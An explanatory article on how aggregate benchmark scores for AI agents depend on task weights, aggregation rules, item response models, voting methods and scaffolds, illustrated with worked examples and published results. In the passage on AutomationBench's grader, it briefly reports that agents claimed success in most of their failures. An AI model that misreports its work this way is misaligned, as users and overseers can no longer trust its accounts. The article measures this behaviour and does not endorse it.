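# Task-conditional and adaptive evaluation of AI agents: why one aggregate score is not enough

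## What an agent's score averages over

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act on a computer. It can call a web service, edit a file or run a program, then read the result and decide what to do next. Developers and buyers compare agents largely by benchmark scores, which give the percentage of a set of tasks that each agent completed. This percentage is an average, so it depends on which tasks are in the set and how much each one counts. Task-conditional evaluation reports success separately for different kinds of task, grouped for instance by subject, length or difficulty. Adaptive evaluation picks or writes the next task based on how the agent did on earlier ones. Both borrow much of their mathematics from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who took different exams.

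### One task and its grader

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), from the automation company Zapier, gives agents office tasks that span several applications. In one task, a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event overlap at two o'clock on 20 February 2026. The agent has to find the company's meeting-priority policy in a spreadsheet, decide which event takes precedence, mark the other as rescheduled in its title, and post a summary with both identifiers to a Slack channel. It also has to work out how to reach these applications, using one tool to search the documentation of about 500 web functions across 47 simulated applications and another to call them, in at most 50 steps.

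The prompts, tools and control code around a model are called the *scaffold*, or harness. As Anthropic says in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. The same model with different tools is therefore a different agent. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.6% of AutomationBench tasks with the standard tools and 14.3% with only the tools each task required.

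A *grader* decides whether the agent succeeded. In AutomationBench, it is a program that inspects only the final state of the simulated applications. An agent that updates a record five times scores the same as one that updates it once, provided the record ends up right. Some checks fail an agent that does too much, such as one that emails the whole company to be sure of reaching the right person. The grader gives no partial credit and ignores the agent's own account of its work, which is prudent because Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of its failures and Gemini in 91%. Graders for coding tasks also check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that in SWE-bench the agent receives a real bug report and the code as it stood before the repair. The grader then runs tests that the agent has never seen, some to check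 that the bug is fixed and others to check that everything that worked before still works.

A *task suite* is a fixed collection of tasks with their environments and graders. The public part of AutomationBench has 600 tasks, 100 each in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources.

### The table behind the score

The raw result of an evaluation is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Each cell is 1 if the agent succeeded, 0 if it failed, or blank if it never attempted the task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, combined 17 suites into one such table, with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds.

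An agent's usual score is the mean of its row of task results, and two agents can have nearly the same mean while solving mostly different tasks. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 passed 9.9% of the AutomationBench tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.6%. Yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved, and both solved only 17% of the tasks that at least one of them solved. Some of this mismatch is presumably luck, because each score came from a single run, and an agent that solves a task half of the time will, on average, get a different result on half of its reruns.

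Evaluators often have an agent attempt each task several times. *Pass@1* is the success rate on a single attempt, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If an agent solves a task in 75% of independent attempts, its pass@3 on that task is 98% (1 − 0.25³) and its pass^3 is 42% (0.75³). For a whole suite, pass@3 can't be calculated from pass@1 alone, because it also depends on how the success rate varies across tasks. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@3 are both 50%. If it instead solves every task half of the time, its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@3 is 87.5%. The choice of measure makes a large difference in practice. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) found that pass@4 exceeded pass@1 by 17.7 to 20.4 points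 for four comparable agents on tau2-bench, a suite of customer-service conversations. Below, "success rate" means pass@1.

### Weights, target mix and estimand

Now sort the columns of the table into types of task. The success rate of an agent on one type is its *task-conditional score* for that type. The *aggregate score* is the sum, over all types, of weight times success rate:

S(a) = w₁·p₁(a) + w₂·p₂(a) + … + wₙ·pₙ(a)

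Here pᵢ(a) is the success rate of agent a on tasks of type i, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. A plain average over tasks also has weights, though nobody may have chosen them, because each type counts in proportion to its number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks in unequal numbers from 12 software projects, so a few projects dominate the score. Composite indexes use weights chosen by hand. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine suites in its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, and HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, each get 10% of the weight, so one Terminal-Bench task counts as much as about 15 HLE-Diamond questions.

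Take two invented agents and three types of task.

| Agent | Coding | Web | Office | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 50% | 66% | 56.7% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 55% | 59% | 58.3% |

When coding has a weight of 0.6 and web and office tasks have 0.2 each, agent A scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 and leads agent B by seven points. With equal weights, B leads by about 1.7 points, although neither agent has changed. The gap between their scores is a weighted average of A's 20-point lead in coding and its deficits of 20 points on web tasks and 5 on office tasks. If web and office tasks share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever coding makes up more than about 38% of the total. An agent that was better at all three types of task would lead under any choice of weights.

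The question "which is better, A or B?" has no answer until someone specifies the tasks. The *target mix* is the distribution of tasks that a score is meant to cover. It is one part of the *estimand*, the exact quantity that the score is supposed to estimate. A complete estimand also specifies what counts as success, how many attempts the agent gets and what resources it may use. For example, an accounting firm might want to know the probability that agent A, in one attempt and for less than two dollars, correctly completes a task drawn at random from last year's work. A published average over other tasks may not be close to that probability. Huang argues that the unadjusted average remains a valid score for the mix the evaluators used, but that a claim about another mix needs its own calculation. Sometimes the data do not allow that calculation. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded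 web-agent runs, the Llama agent has no runs on one of the four groups of tasks, so any score that gives weight to that group has to rely on a guess about how the agent would perform there.

Even with the mix settled, a single accuracy figure can be an estimate of two different quantities, which the February 2026 *New Report* from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on exactly the tasks in the suite. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar tasks from which the suite is a sample, and its margin of error is larger because another sample would have given another score. AutomationBench shows roughly how much larger. Shepard and Salimans report that scores typically vary by less than 1% between runs on the same tasks. But if about 600 tasks are treated as a random sample, a score near 10% has a 95% margin of about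 2.4 points either way, so the 0.3-point gap between Opus and Gemini doesn't show which would do better on the wider population. The larger margin still covers only tasks like those in the suite, so it doesn't account for systematic differences between the suite and the work one cares about.

### What the score is for

Someone choosing an agent for their own work should weight the tasks as that work does. Artificial Analysis offers a rough version of this by profession. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives the firm's run of AutomationBench 35% of the weight in the index for strategy and operations and 5% in the one for law, where recall of legal knowledge gets 30%. The weights reflect how often each capability appears in the field's tasks; a buyer may also want to consider how serious a mistake would be. The tasks should match the work in difficulty as well as subject. Shepard and Salimans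 deliberately made their tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, misleading names and policies that override one another. They also wrote a set of simple workflows to check their software, which they leave out of the score. Anthropic's small model Haiku passed 97% of the simple workflows and 1.5% of the scored tasks, so the score would be of very little use to an office that wants to automate simple routines.

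Tracking progress requires different tasks. The level of the score matters less than whether it separates each generation of agents from the last, so tasks that every agent solves are no help. In August 2026 the team behind Terminal-Bench, a suite of tasks that agents carry out mostly at a computer's command line, removed two tasks because every model in the latest families had solved them in five attempts out of five. Harder tasks also widen the gaps between agents. Terminal-Bench reports that the models Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. These changes make sense for following the frontier, but they make the suite less representative for a buyer whose work is mostly easy tasks.

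Some people evaluate agents to find dangerous failures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) cites a definition of evaluations as tests that give early warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. An average over ordinary work is poorly suited to this. If a hazardous situation makes up 1% of the target mix and the agent mishandles it every time, the aggregate score drops by at most one point. Testers therefore have to fill the suite with rare and hostile situations, and the resulting success rate no longer describes ordinary use. The number of attempts also matters, because an agent that respects a safeguard in 99% of independent trials has only a 37% chance of respecting it in 100 consecutive trials. A grader may also give harmful actions and harmless failures the same score. In the version of AutomationBench that Artificial Analysis runs, an agent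 earns zero on a task whether it breaks a guardrail or does nothing.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Sorting tasks into types leaves a good deal of variety inside each type, since one coding task may take a single line and another a redesign. *Item response models* deal with this by giving each task a difficulty of its own. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply the simplest of them, the one-parameter or Rasch model, to coding agents. It assigns one number θ (ability) to each agent and one number β (difficulty) to each task, and predicts

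P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

For an agent of ability 1 and three tasks of difficulty 0, 1 and 3, the model predicts success rates of 73%, 50% and 12%, an average of 45%. For an agent of ability 2, the rates are 88%, 73% and 27%, an average of 63%. Without the easiest task, the averages fall to 31% and 50%, although neither agent's ability has changed. The model is attractive because, in principle, ability does not depend on which tasks the agent took. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its Capabilities Index relies on this property, as does the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare models released years apart.

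Ability θ and difficulty β can't be observed directly, so a fitting program estimates them all together, choosing the values whose predicted probabilities best match the ones and zeros in the table. It skips the empty cells. Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Krsteski and Meyer set it at the average ability. In their table, the fitted model gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure 93.7% of the time. When every task had the same difficulty, the figure was 71.5%. Differences between tasks evidently provide much of the information needed to predict success, though the comparison uses the same results the model was fitted to, which makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it would on new results.

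The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* a for each task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − β))

Discrimination is the steepness of the curve around the point where ability equals difficulty. On a task of difficulty 1.5 with a discrimination of 1, the two agents above, with abilities 1 and 2, succeed 38% and 62% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, the rates are 18% and 82%. With 0.2, they are 48% and 52%, so the task barely distinguishes the agents. The one-parameter model is the special case in which the discrimination, a, is 1 for every task.

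Discrimination is hard to estimate, which makes it difficult to choose steep tasks for a short test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this on two suites of safety tests. The researchers split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items had only 28% of their first-half discrimination on one suite and 38% on the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

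Krsteski and Meyer point out that fitted difficulty reflects anything that makes agents fail, including an overly strict grader or an impossible task. It also may not match human judgement. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for 22 language models.

Neither model can represent agents A and B, because A is better at coding and B is better on the web. As long as discrimination is positive, both models give the agent with more ability a better chance on *every* task. When the one-parameter model is fitted to a complete table of their results, it assigns the higher ability to whichever agent solved more tasks in total. That depends on how many coding tasks the table contains, so the task counts again act as weights. Multidimensional models, which *Cost-Efficient Estimation of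 General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes, avoid this by giving each agent several abilities and letting each task depend on them in different proportions. An agent then has no single number unless someone chooses weights for the abilities.

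## How task weights and aggregation rules change the ranking

Changing the weights reversed the ranking of the invented agents A and B in the first section, but a reasonable change may be too small to reverse the ranking of two real agents. Huang tested how often reweighting reverses rankings, using published results from five agent benchmarks. Clear reversals were rare. Far more often, the agents were too close under the new weights to tell from the data which was better.

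### Recalculating a comparison for another mix

Huang treats a ranking as a series of claims that one agent is better than another, and tests each claim separately. For example, two agents near the top of SWE-bench Verified solved 79.2% and 78.8% of its 500 tasks. To compare them for a reader who cares equally about all 12 software projects in the suite, the analyst first checks that both agents attempted tasks from every project. The task types that all the compared agents have attempted are their *common support*. If the reader's target mix of tasks gives weight to a type outside the common support, Huang labels the comparison "unsupported". The analyst can drop the missing type, but the result then describes a different mix.

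In the second step, *standardization*, the analyst recalculates the weighted sum from the first section, using each project's target weight (here one twelfth) instead of a weight based on its number of tasks.

The analyst then estimates how much the gap between the two agents depends on which tasks are in the suite. In a *bootstrap*, the analyst repeatedly draws tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Huang declares a winner only if this interval excludes zero and the estimated gap is at least two percentage points. The two-point margin is a convention for when nobody has specified how large a difference would matter. A buyer who knows the cost of switching agents should base the margin on that cost.

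A comparison is "underpowered" if it has no clear winner. The name is slightly misleading, since more tasks would not help if the true gap is under two points. A comparison is "target-sensitive" if the new weights produce a clear winner that reverses the published order, or if they change the gap by clearly more than the margin. It is "stable" if it has a clear winner and is not target-sensitive.

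Huang checked the labels on simulated agents with known success rates. In one set of 300 simulations, one agent truly led on all four task types, and the procedure labelled 99.7% of the comparisons as stable. A simpler rule, based only on how far the estimated gap moved and not on sampling error, wrongly labelled 47 of the 300 as target-sensitive. Anyone who reweights a leaderboard without calculating the uncertainty can easily mistake noise for an effect of the weights.

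### Reversals and unresolved differences

The table gives Huang's results when every group of tasks counts equally.

| Benchmark | Groups given equal weight | Largest change in any score | Unresolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top ten | Software projects | 12.0 points (all 134 submissions) | 39 of 45 |
| AgentRewardBench | Web benchmarks | 5.1 points | 2 of 6 |
| tau2-bench | Service domains | 2.2 points | 6 of 6 |
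| DataAgentBench | Datasets | 9.2 points | 10 of 28 |
| Open Agent | Benchmarks | 2.7 points | 0 of 66 |

On SWE-bench Verified, weighting projects equally lowers the score of Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus from 79.2% to 76.8% and that of TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code from 78.8% to 78.0%, which puts TRAE ahead. Its 1.2-point lead does not establish a reversal, since it is below the margin and the intervals around the two scores overlap, running from 69.0% to 83.3% for Live-SWE-agent and from 69.4% to 84.6% for TRAE. These intervals are about twice as wide as the roughly seven points expected for the plain average over 500 tasks. They are wider because a project with few tasks counts as much as one with many, which gives each of its results more influence on the score.

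The top ten submissions form 45 pairs, of which five are stable and one is target-sensitive, so at most one is a true reversal. When Huang widens the intervals to allow for testing 45 pairs at once, they don't separate any pair. The top ten are a hard case because their scores are the closest, so this result is little evidence of whether the benchmark can distinguish the first submission from the hundredth.

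AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by four web agents. Since the Llama agent has no runs on the visual tasks, Huang leaves those tasks out and weights the other three task groups equally. All four agents' scores fall, but their ranking stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays first under each of 1,000 small random changes to the equal weights.

Changing the grader affected the results on this benchmark more than changing the weights did. Human experts judged Claude the most successful agent, but GPT-4o-mini, acting as an automatic judge, ranked GPT-4o first. The automatic judge overstated the success rate by 7.9 points on average, and a program that checked the outcome understated it by 8.6 points. Each reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents. Reweighting can't correct these errors because it uses the grader's success rates.

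The tau2-bench results show the same contrast. Equal domain weights moved scores by at most 2.2 points, but o4-mini's success rate on the telecom tasks ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four ways of running the test. Huang also subtracted a penalty for each dollar an agent spent per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when the penalty was below about five percentage points of success per dollar, and o4-mini ranked first above that. Even without the cost penalty, the results did not resolve which agent was better in any of the six pairs on this benchmark, so these changes in rank reflect estimates, not established differences in ability.

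All 66 pairs among Open Agent's top 12 kept their order, with gaps large enough to be labeled stable, and the leader scored 78.4% under the original weights and 78.7% under equal ones. This is good evidence that the weights matter little there. However, the published data contain only group averages, so Huang could not calculate sampling error from individual tasks, which makes "stable" a weaker finding here than on SWE-bench Verified.

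### How far the weights must move

Huang also calculates the smallest change of weights that would erase a lead, and calls it the *sign-flip radius*. For a pair of agents a and b, let dᵢ be a's success rate minus b's on tasks of type i, let wᵢ be the original weights, and let vᵢ be the new ones. The radius is the smallest possible value of

|v₁ − w₁| + |v₂ − w₂| + … + |vₙ − wₙ|

for which v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ is zero or less. The new weights must still add up to 1, and none may be negative.

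The invented agent A is 20 points ahead of B on coding, 20 behind on web tasks and 5 behind on office tasks. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A leads by seven points overall. The quickest way to erase this lead is to move weight from coding, A's best type relative to B, to web tasks, its worst. Each percentage point moved reduces the lead by 0.4 points, because it replaces a 20-point advantage with a 20-point deficit. A shift of 7 / 0.4 = 17.5 percentage points therefore produces a tie at 59%, with weights of 0.425, 0.375 and 0.2. The radius is 0.35, since it counts both the 0.175 taken from coding and the 0.175 added to web tasks.

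Shifting weight from coding to office tasks would produce a tie only after 28 percentage points. Moving 12.5 points from coding to web tasks is enough to reduce A's lead to the two-point margin. If A led on all three task types, no change of weights could produce a tie, and the radius would be infinite.

The radius, the smallest shift in task weights that erases a lead, depends on how the analyst sorts tasks into types. Using finer types can lower the radius but never raise it, because it allows more ways of moving weight. If every task is its own type and each agent has one attempt, moving 3.5 percentage points of weight from tasks that only agent A solved to tasks that only agent B solved erases A's seven-point lead, though nobody has a reason to want exactly those weights. The radius is useful when users encounter the task types in different proportions, a question covered in the section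 on building task suites. The calculation also treats the measured success rates as exact, so a large radius doesn't rule out that the lead is due to chance.

### Means, normalized means and votes

Weights are only part of an aggregation rule. A third invented agent, C, is good at coding and office tasks but poor on the web. The last four columns show the results of applying different rules to the same nine success rates.

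| Agent | Coding | Web | Office | Mean, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Mean, equal weights | Mean after rescaling to 0–1 | Nash averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 50% | **66%** | 56.7% | 0.44 | 47.5% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 55% | 59% | **58.3%** | 0.44 | **56.25%** |
| C | 70% | 30% | 65% | 61% | 55% | **0.50** | **56.25%** |

One way to *normalize* scores is to rescale them within each type of task, so that the best agent gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get a value in proportion between them. The agents' coding scores span 20 points, so A's 10-point lead over C on coding counts for 0.5. Their scores on office tasks span only 15 points, so a 10-point difference there counts for 0.67. Rescaling therefore gives more influence to task types on which the agents' scores are closer together, and this puts C first.

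The result also depends on which other agents are tested. Without C, rescaling gives B a mean of 0.67 and A a mean of 0.33. Adding C makes them tie, although neither agent's scores have changed. AgentBench, a suite of eight environments for language models acting as agents, instead normalizes by dividing each score by the average of all agents on that task. In the example, this gives coding a weight of 26%, web tasks 42% and office tasks 32%. Web tasks get the most weight because the agents score lowest on them. Some normalization is necessary when one task is measured in seconds and another in points. Success rates already share a scale, so normalizing them only changes the weights, and in a way that is hard to see.

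Voting avoids the problem of units. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. Under *pairwise majority*, one agent beats another if it ranks higher on more tasks. An agent that beats every other is the *Condorcet winner*.

The three invented agents have no Condorcet winner. B beats A on web and office tasks, A beats C on coding and web tasks, and C beats B on coding and office tasks, each by two votes to one. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and no ranking agrees with all three majorities. The *Borda count*, which awards points by place in each ranking, gives a three-way tie because every agent comes first once, second once and last once. If coding has a weight of 0.6 and the other two tasks 0.2 each, the cycle disappears, but only because coding then holds a majority of the weight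 and decides every comparison.

Voting also discards the size of each difference, so B's five-point lead over A on office tasks counts as much as A's 20-point lead on coding. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be useful. They favour the *maximal lottery*, a rule that handles cycles by returning probabilities. It finds the mixture of agents that no other mixture would beat on balance in pairwise votes. For A, B and C, the mixture is one third each, which fairly describes a table with no overall winner.

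No voting rule has every desirable property. Ideally, a rule would always pick the Condorcet winner, an agent that beats each rival on most tasks, if there is one. If an agent wins on two separate halves of a suite, the rule would also pick it on the whole suite. Every rule that returns a definite winner lacks at least one of these properties, but the maximal lottery, which can choose between agents at random, has both. Ranking agents by mean score has the second property but can reject a Condorcet winner that wins many tasks narrowly and loses a few badly.

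In practice, the choice between voting rules may hardly matter. Lanctot and colleagues compared eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari video games. No two games produced the same ranking, yet all nine voting rules they tried ranked Rainbow first. Only one agent, A3C, changed its position relative to the others. It came second when only first places counted and fourth or fifth under most other rules. On AgentBench, GPT-4 came first under all nine rules.

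### Letting the agents determine the weights

Adding many near-copies of one task to a suite, deliberately or not, increases that task's weight in a mean score. *Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes this effect. Lanctot and colleagues explain it as a game between two players. One chooses a mix of agents to maximize the average score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its mix. Each agent's final score is its average over the equilibrium mix of tasks. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

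For A, B and C, the equilibrium mix is 25% web tasks, 75% office tasks and no coding. All three agents do at least as well on coding as on anything else, so the player who wants low scores gives it no weight. B and C tie at 56.25%, and A drops to last place with 47.5%. Adding a hundred copies of the coding tasks would not change these scores. But this also means that a firm that mostly needs coding can't give it more weight by adding coding tasks, and that coding, A's main strength, has no effect on A's score.

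Lanctot and colleagues found the same behaviour in real data. On the Atari results, Nash averaging gave weight to only 4 of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that acts at random, it again gave weight to four games, only one of which was among the original four. On AgentBench, it gave weight to two of the eight tasks, with 86.5% on web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 was not first. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the weights depend on which agents are being compared, the score does not estimate success on any fixed set of tasks. The method is better suited to finding tasks where the leading agents are weak.

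Changing the aggregation rule does not always change the ranking much. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared a plain mean over image-recognition tasks with several alternatives, including Balduzzi and colleagues' weighting scheme. Every alternative produced a ranking whose Kendall correlation with the plain mean's ranking was above 0.87. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so fewer than 7% of the pairs changed order.

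### Arrow's theorem and its limits

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some defect of this kind. Suppose that at least two voters, which may be tasks or metrics, each rank at least three agents. Arrow's theorem states that no rule can turn every possible combination of such rankings into a complete overall ranking without cycles and also satisfy these conditions:

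- If every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single voter decides the overall order in every case.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on where C stands. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Pairwise majority meets the three conditions but can produce cycles, while the Borda count never produces cycles but violates independence. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of each problem from HELM, a framework that records the accuracy, running time and answer length of language models. It treats these metrics as voters. Pairwise majority produced a cycle on formal logic questions, where GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. On world history questions, the Borda count, which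 ranks models by their average place across the metrics, put Claude 3 Opus above GPT-3.5 in a set of 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, reversed that order because Claude lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not.

Arrow's theorem doesn't make every benchmark ranking arbitrary, because it applies to rules that use only rankings, and a mean of success rates also uses the size of the differences. Such a mean never produces a cycle, and adding another agent doesn't change the means of the others. But someone has to choose the weights, which determine how many points gained on web tasks make up for a point lost on coding. Those weights are easier to defend for success rates than for a combination of accuracy, seconds and bytes.

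The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the troublesome ones. Gordienko and colleagues base their reply on this point, describing three patterns under which pairwise majority gives a complete ranking and satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. For the first two patterns, this is guaranteed only with an odd number of voters.

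In a *single-peaked* pattern, one can line up the models so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. On questions about human ageing, the line runs from GPT-4-1106 through GPT-4-0613 to GPT-3.5. GPT-4-1106 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-4-0613 on length and GPT-3.5 on time. GPT-4-0613 never ranks last, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics. The invented agents can't form such a line, because each of them comes last on one type of task. In a *group-separable* pattern, any set of models contains a group that each metric ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest. In the third pattern, near-agreement, any two metrics disagree on the order of at most one pair of models.

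The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on HELM's 57 subjects. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held on all 57 subjects. When all the metrics measured accuracy, the single-peaked pattern held on all 57 subjects in 99% of cases. This is unsurprising, because those metrics differ mainly in how much variation in wording they tolerate. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, pairwise majority still gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases on individual subjects, compared with 67% for random rankings across all the combinations. So combining metrics is safest when they measure nearly the same thing, which is also when a single ranking adds the least.

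For other cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking directly whether the majority results give a consistent ranking. If they don't, the evaluator looks for a model that beats all others, and if there is none, for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, only four met one of the three conditions, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. Another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. These tests covered language models and conventional learning programs, so it is still unknown how often agent benchmarks give such results.

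### Why some rankings hold and others change

On some agent benchmarks, the ranking of agents stays almost the same under many scoring formulas. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 tasks in industrial quality control, where agents have to run statistical checks in sequence and stop or change course when a check fails. The score combines four measures of the work, such as numerical accuracy and the choice of the right next step, and is reduced for misuse of methods or of withheld data. The researchers recalculated the scores with 11 other formulas, and the same agent came first every time. Under ten of the formulas, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.98 with the original, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved by more than two places. The other formula, which used only the choice of next step, gave a correlation of 0.90.

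Checking the leader separately was worthwhile because two rankings can correlate very highly and still have different winners. With 13 agents, swapping first and second place lowers the Spearman correlation only to about 0.995.

All 11 formulas use results from the same tasks in the same proportions, so they don't show how a different mix would change the ranking. That can be calculated from scores by category, which *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports for 77 game-development tasks in seven categories. GPT 5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, leads Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code by 72.49% to 71.75%. It scores 9.7 points higher on particles and shaders and 5.4 points lower on scene construction. Moving 4.9 percentage points of weight from particles and shaders to scene construction, the equivalent of about four tasks, erases its lead. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude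 Code scores 54.0% and trails GPT 5.6 Sol in all seven categories, so no reweighting of the categories can put it ahead.

Changing only the weights given to two sets of queries can change which search method ranks first. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that find written instructions, or "skills", for an agent. A method succeeds if its top three results include the suitable skill and leave out a similar but unsuitable one. On 774 queries that the researchers wrote to a fixed pattern, a neural method, the BGE reranker, succeeded 89.3% of the time and a simple word-matching method 65.4%. On 411 queries from existing tasks, word matching did better, succeeding 9.2% of the time compared with 5.6% for the reranker.

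The BGE reranker has the best overall score because patterned queries make up 63% of the test. In a mix of only patterned queries and queries from existing tasks, the published scores imply that word matching leads when patterned queries make up less than about 4%. A third method, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, leads from there to about 27%, and the BGE reranker leads above that. The methods' strengths differ sharply between the two kinds of query, but some of the differences are small in absolute terms. Word matching succeeded on about 38 of the queries from existing tasks, and the BGE reranker on about 23.

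The aggregation formula can affect a ranking as much as the task mix does when it changes which results count most. GSO and SWE-fficiency both measure how well coding agents speed up existing software, and eight agents have results on both. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), the two official rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent matches a reference solution, and scoring SWE-fficiency's results in a similar way reduced the number of differing pairs to 6. Scoring GSO's results with SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean, which gives the worst results the most weight, increased it to 11. Neither shared rule made the rankings match, since the benchmarks also contain different tasks.

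The treatment of missing results can affect a ranking more than the weights do. *CogArena* (2026), a test of agents on interactive psychology experiments, combines three levels of scoring with weights of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. When scores were averaged over all sessions, the models ranked in the same order under four sets of weights, including one that used only the third level. But second to fourth place depended on whether the average included sessions in which the third level could not be measured.

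Changing what a test asks for can reorder agents more than any of the milder changes to the scoring formula. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded financial research reports by ten agents against questions drawn from many expert reports. When they kept only the questions covered by one expert report per task, scores rose by 10.5 points. The Kendall correlation between the new ranking and the full one was 0.60, so about one pair of agents in five changed order.

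A ranking can also stay nearly the same under different scoring formulas without reflecting the ability that matters most to a user. In DMAIC-Bench, the 13 agents' overall scores range from 0.38 to 0.66, and their order barely depends on the formula. But at the 52 points where an agent should have stopped or changed course, each agent chose correctly on its first attempt only 10% to 25% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first overall, was right 12 times, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked eighth, was right 13 times.

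## How far one number per model can be trusted

Vats and Golev point out in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) that public leaderboards for coding agents typically rank by model name and give few details of the scaffold. Such a ranking is useful only if the models would keep much the same order in another scaffold. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds and found that the order can change a great deal. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 7.9 points in the OpenHands scaffold but trailed it by 30.2 points in the PI scaffold. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on each gap is about ±17 points, so chance could explain the lead in OpenHands but probably not the deficit in PI.

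### Splitting up the variation

In 1972 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues published a book on *generalizability theory*, a method for estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each feature of a test. Li and colleagues' results for these two models show the basic idea.

| Model | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
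| Average | 53.2% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's average is 5.6 points above the overall average of 49.2%, and Claude's is 5.6 points below it. These differences are the *model effects*. The *scaffold effects* are plus 4.0 points for OpenHands and minus 4.0 for PI. Adding the effects for Claude and OpenHands to the overall average gives 49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0 = 47.6%, but Claude scored 57.1% in OpenHands. The extra 9.5 points are an *interaction* between model and scaffold, the benefit Claude gets from this pairing.

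The size of an interaction between a model and a scaffold depends on which other models are in the table. *Harness-Bench* (2026) gives the same calculation for ten models in seven scaffolds. Leaving out one model, Qwen3.8, reduced the calculated benefit of the Goose scaffold for GLM-5.3-Flash from 4.6 points to 1.9.

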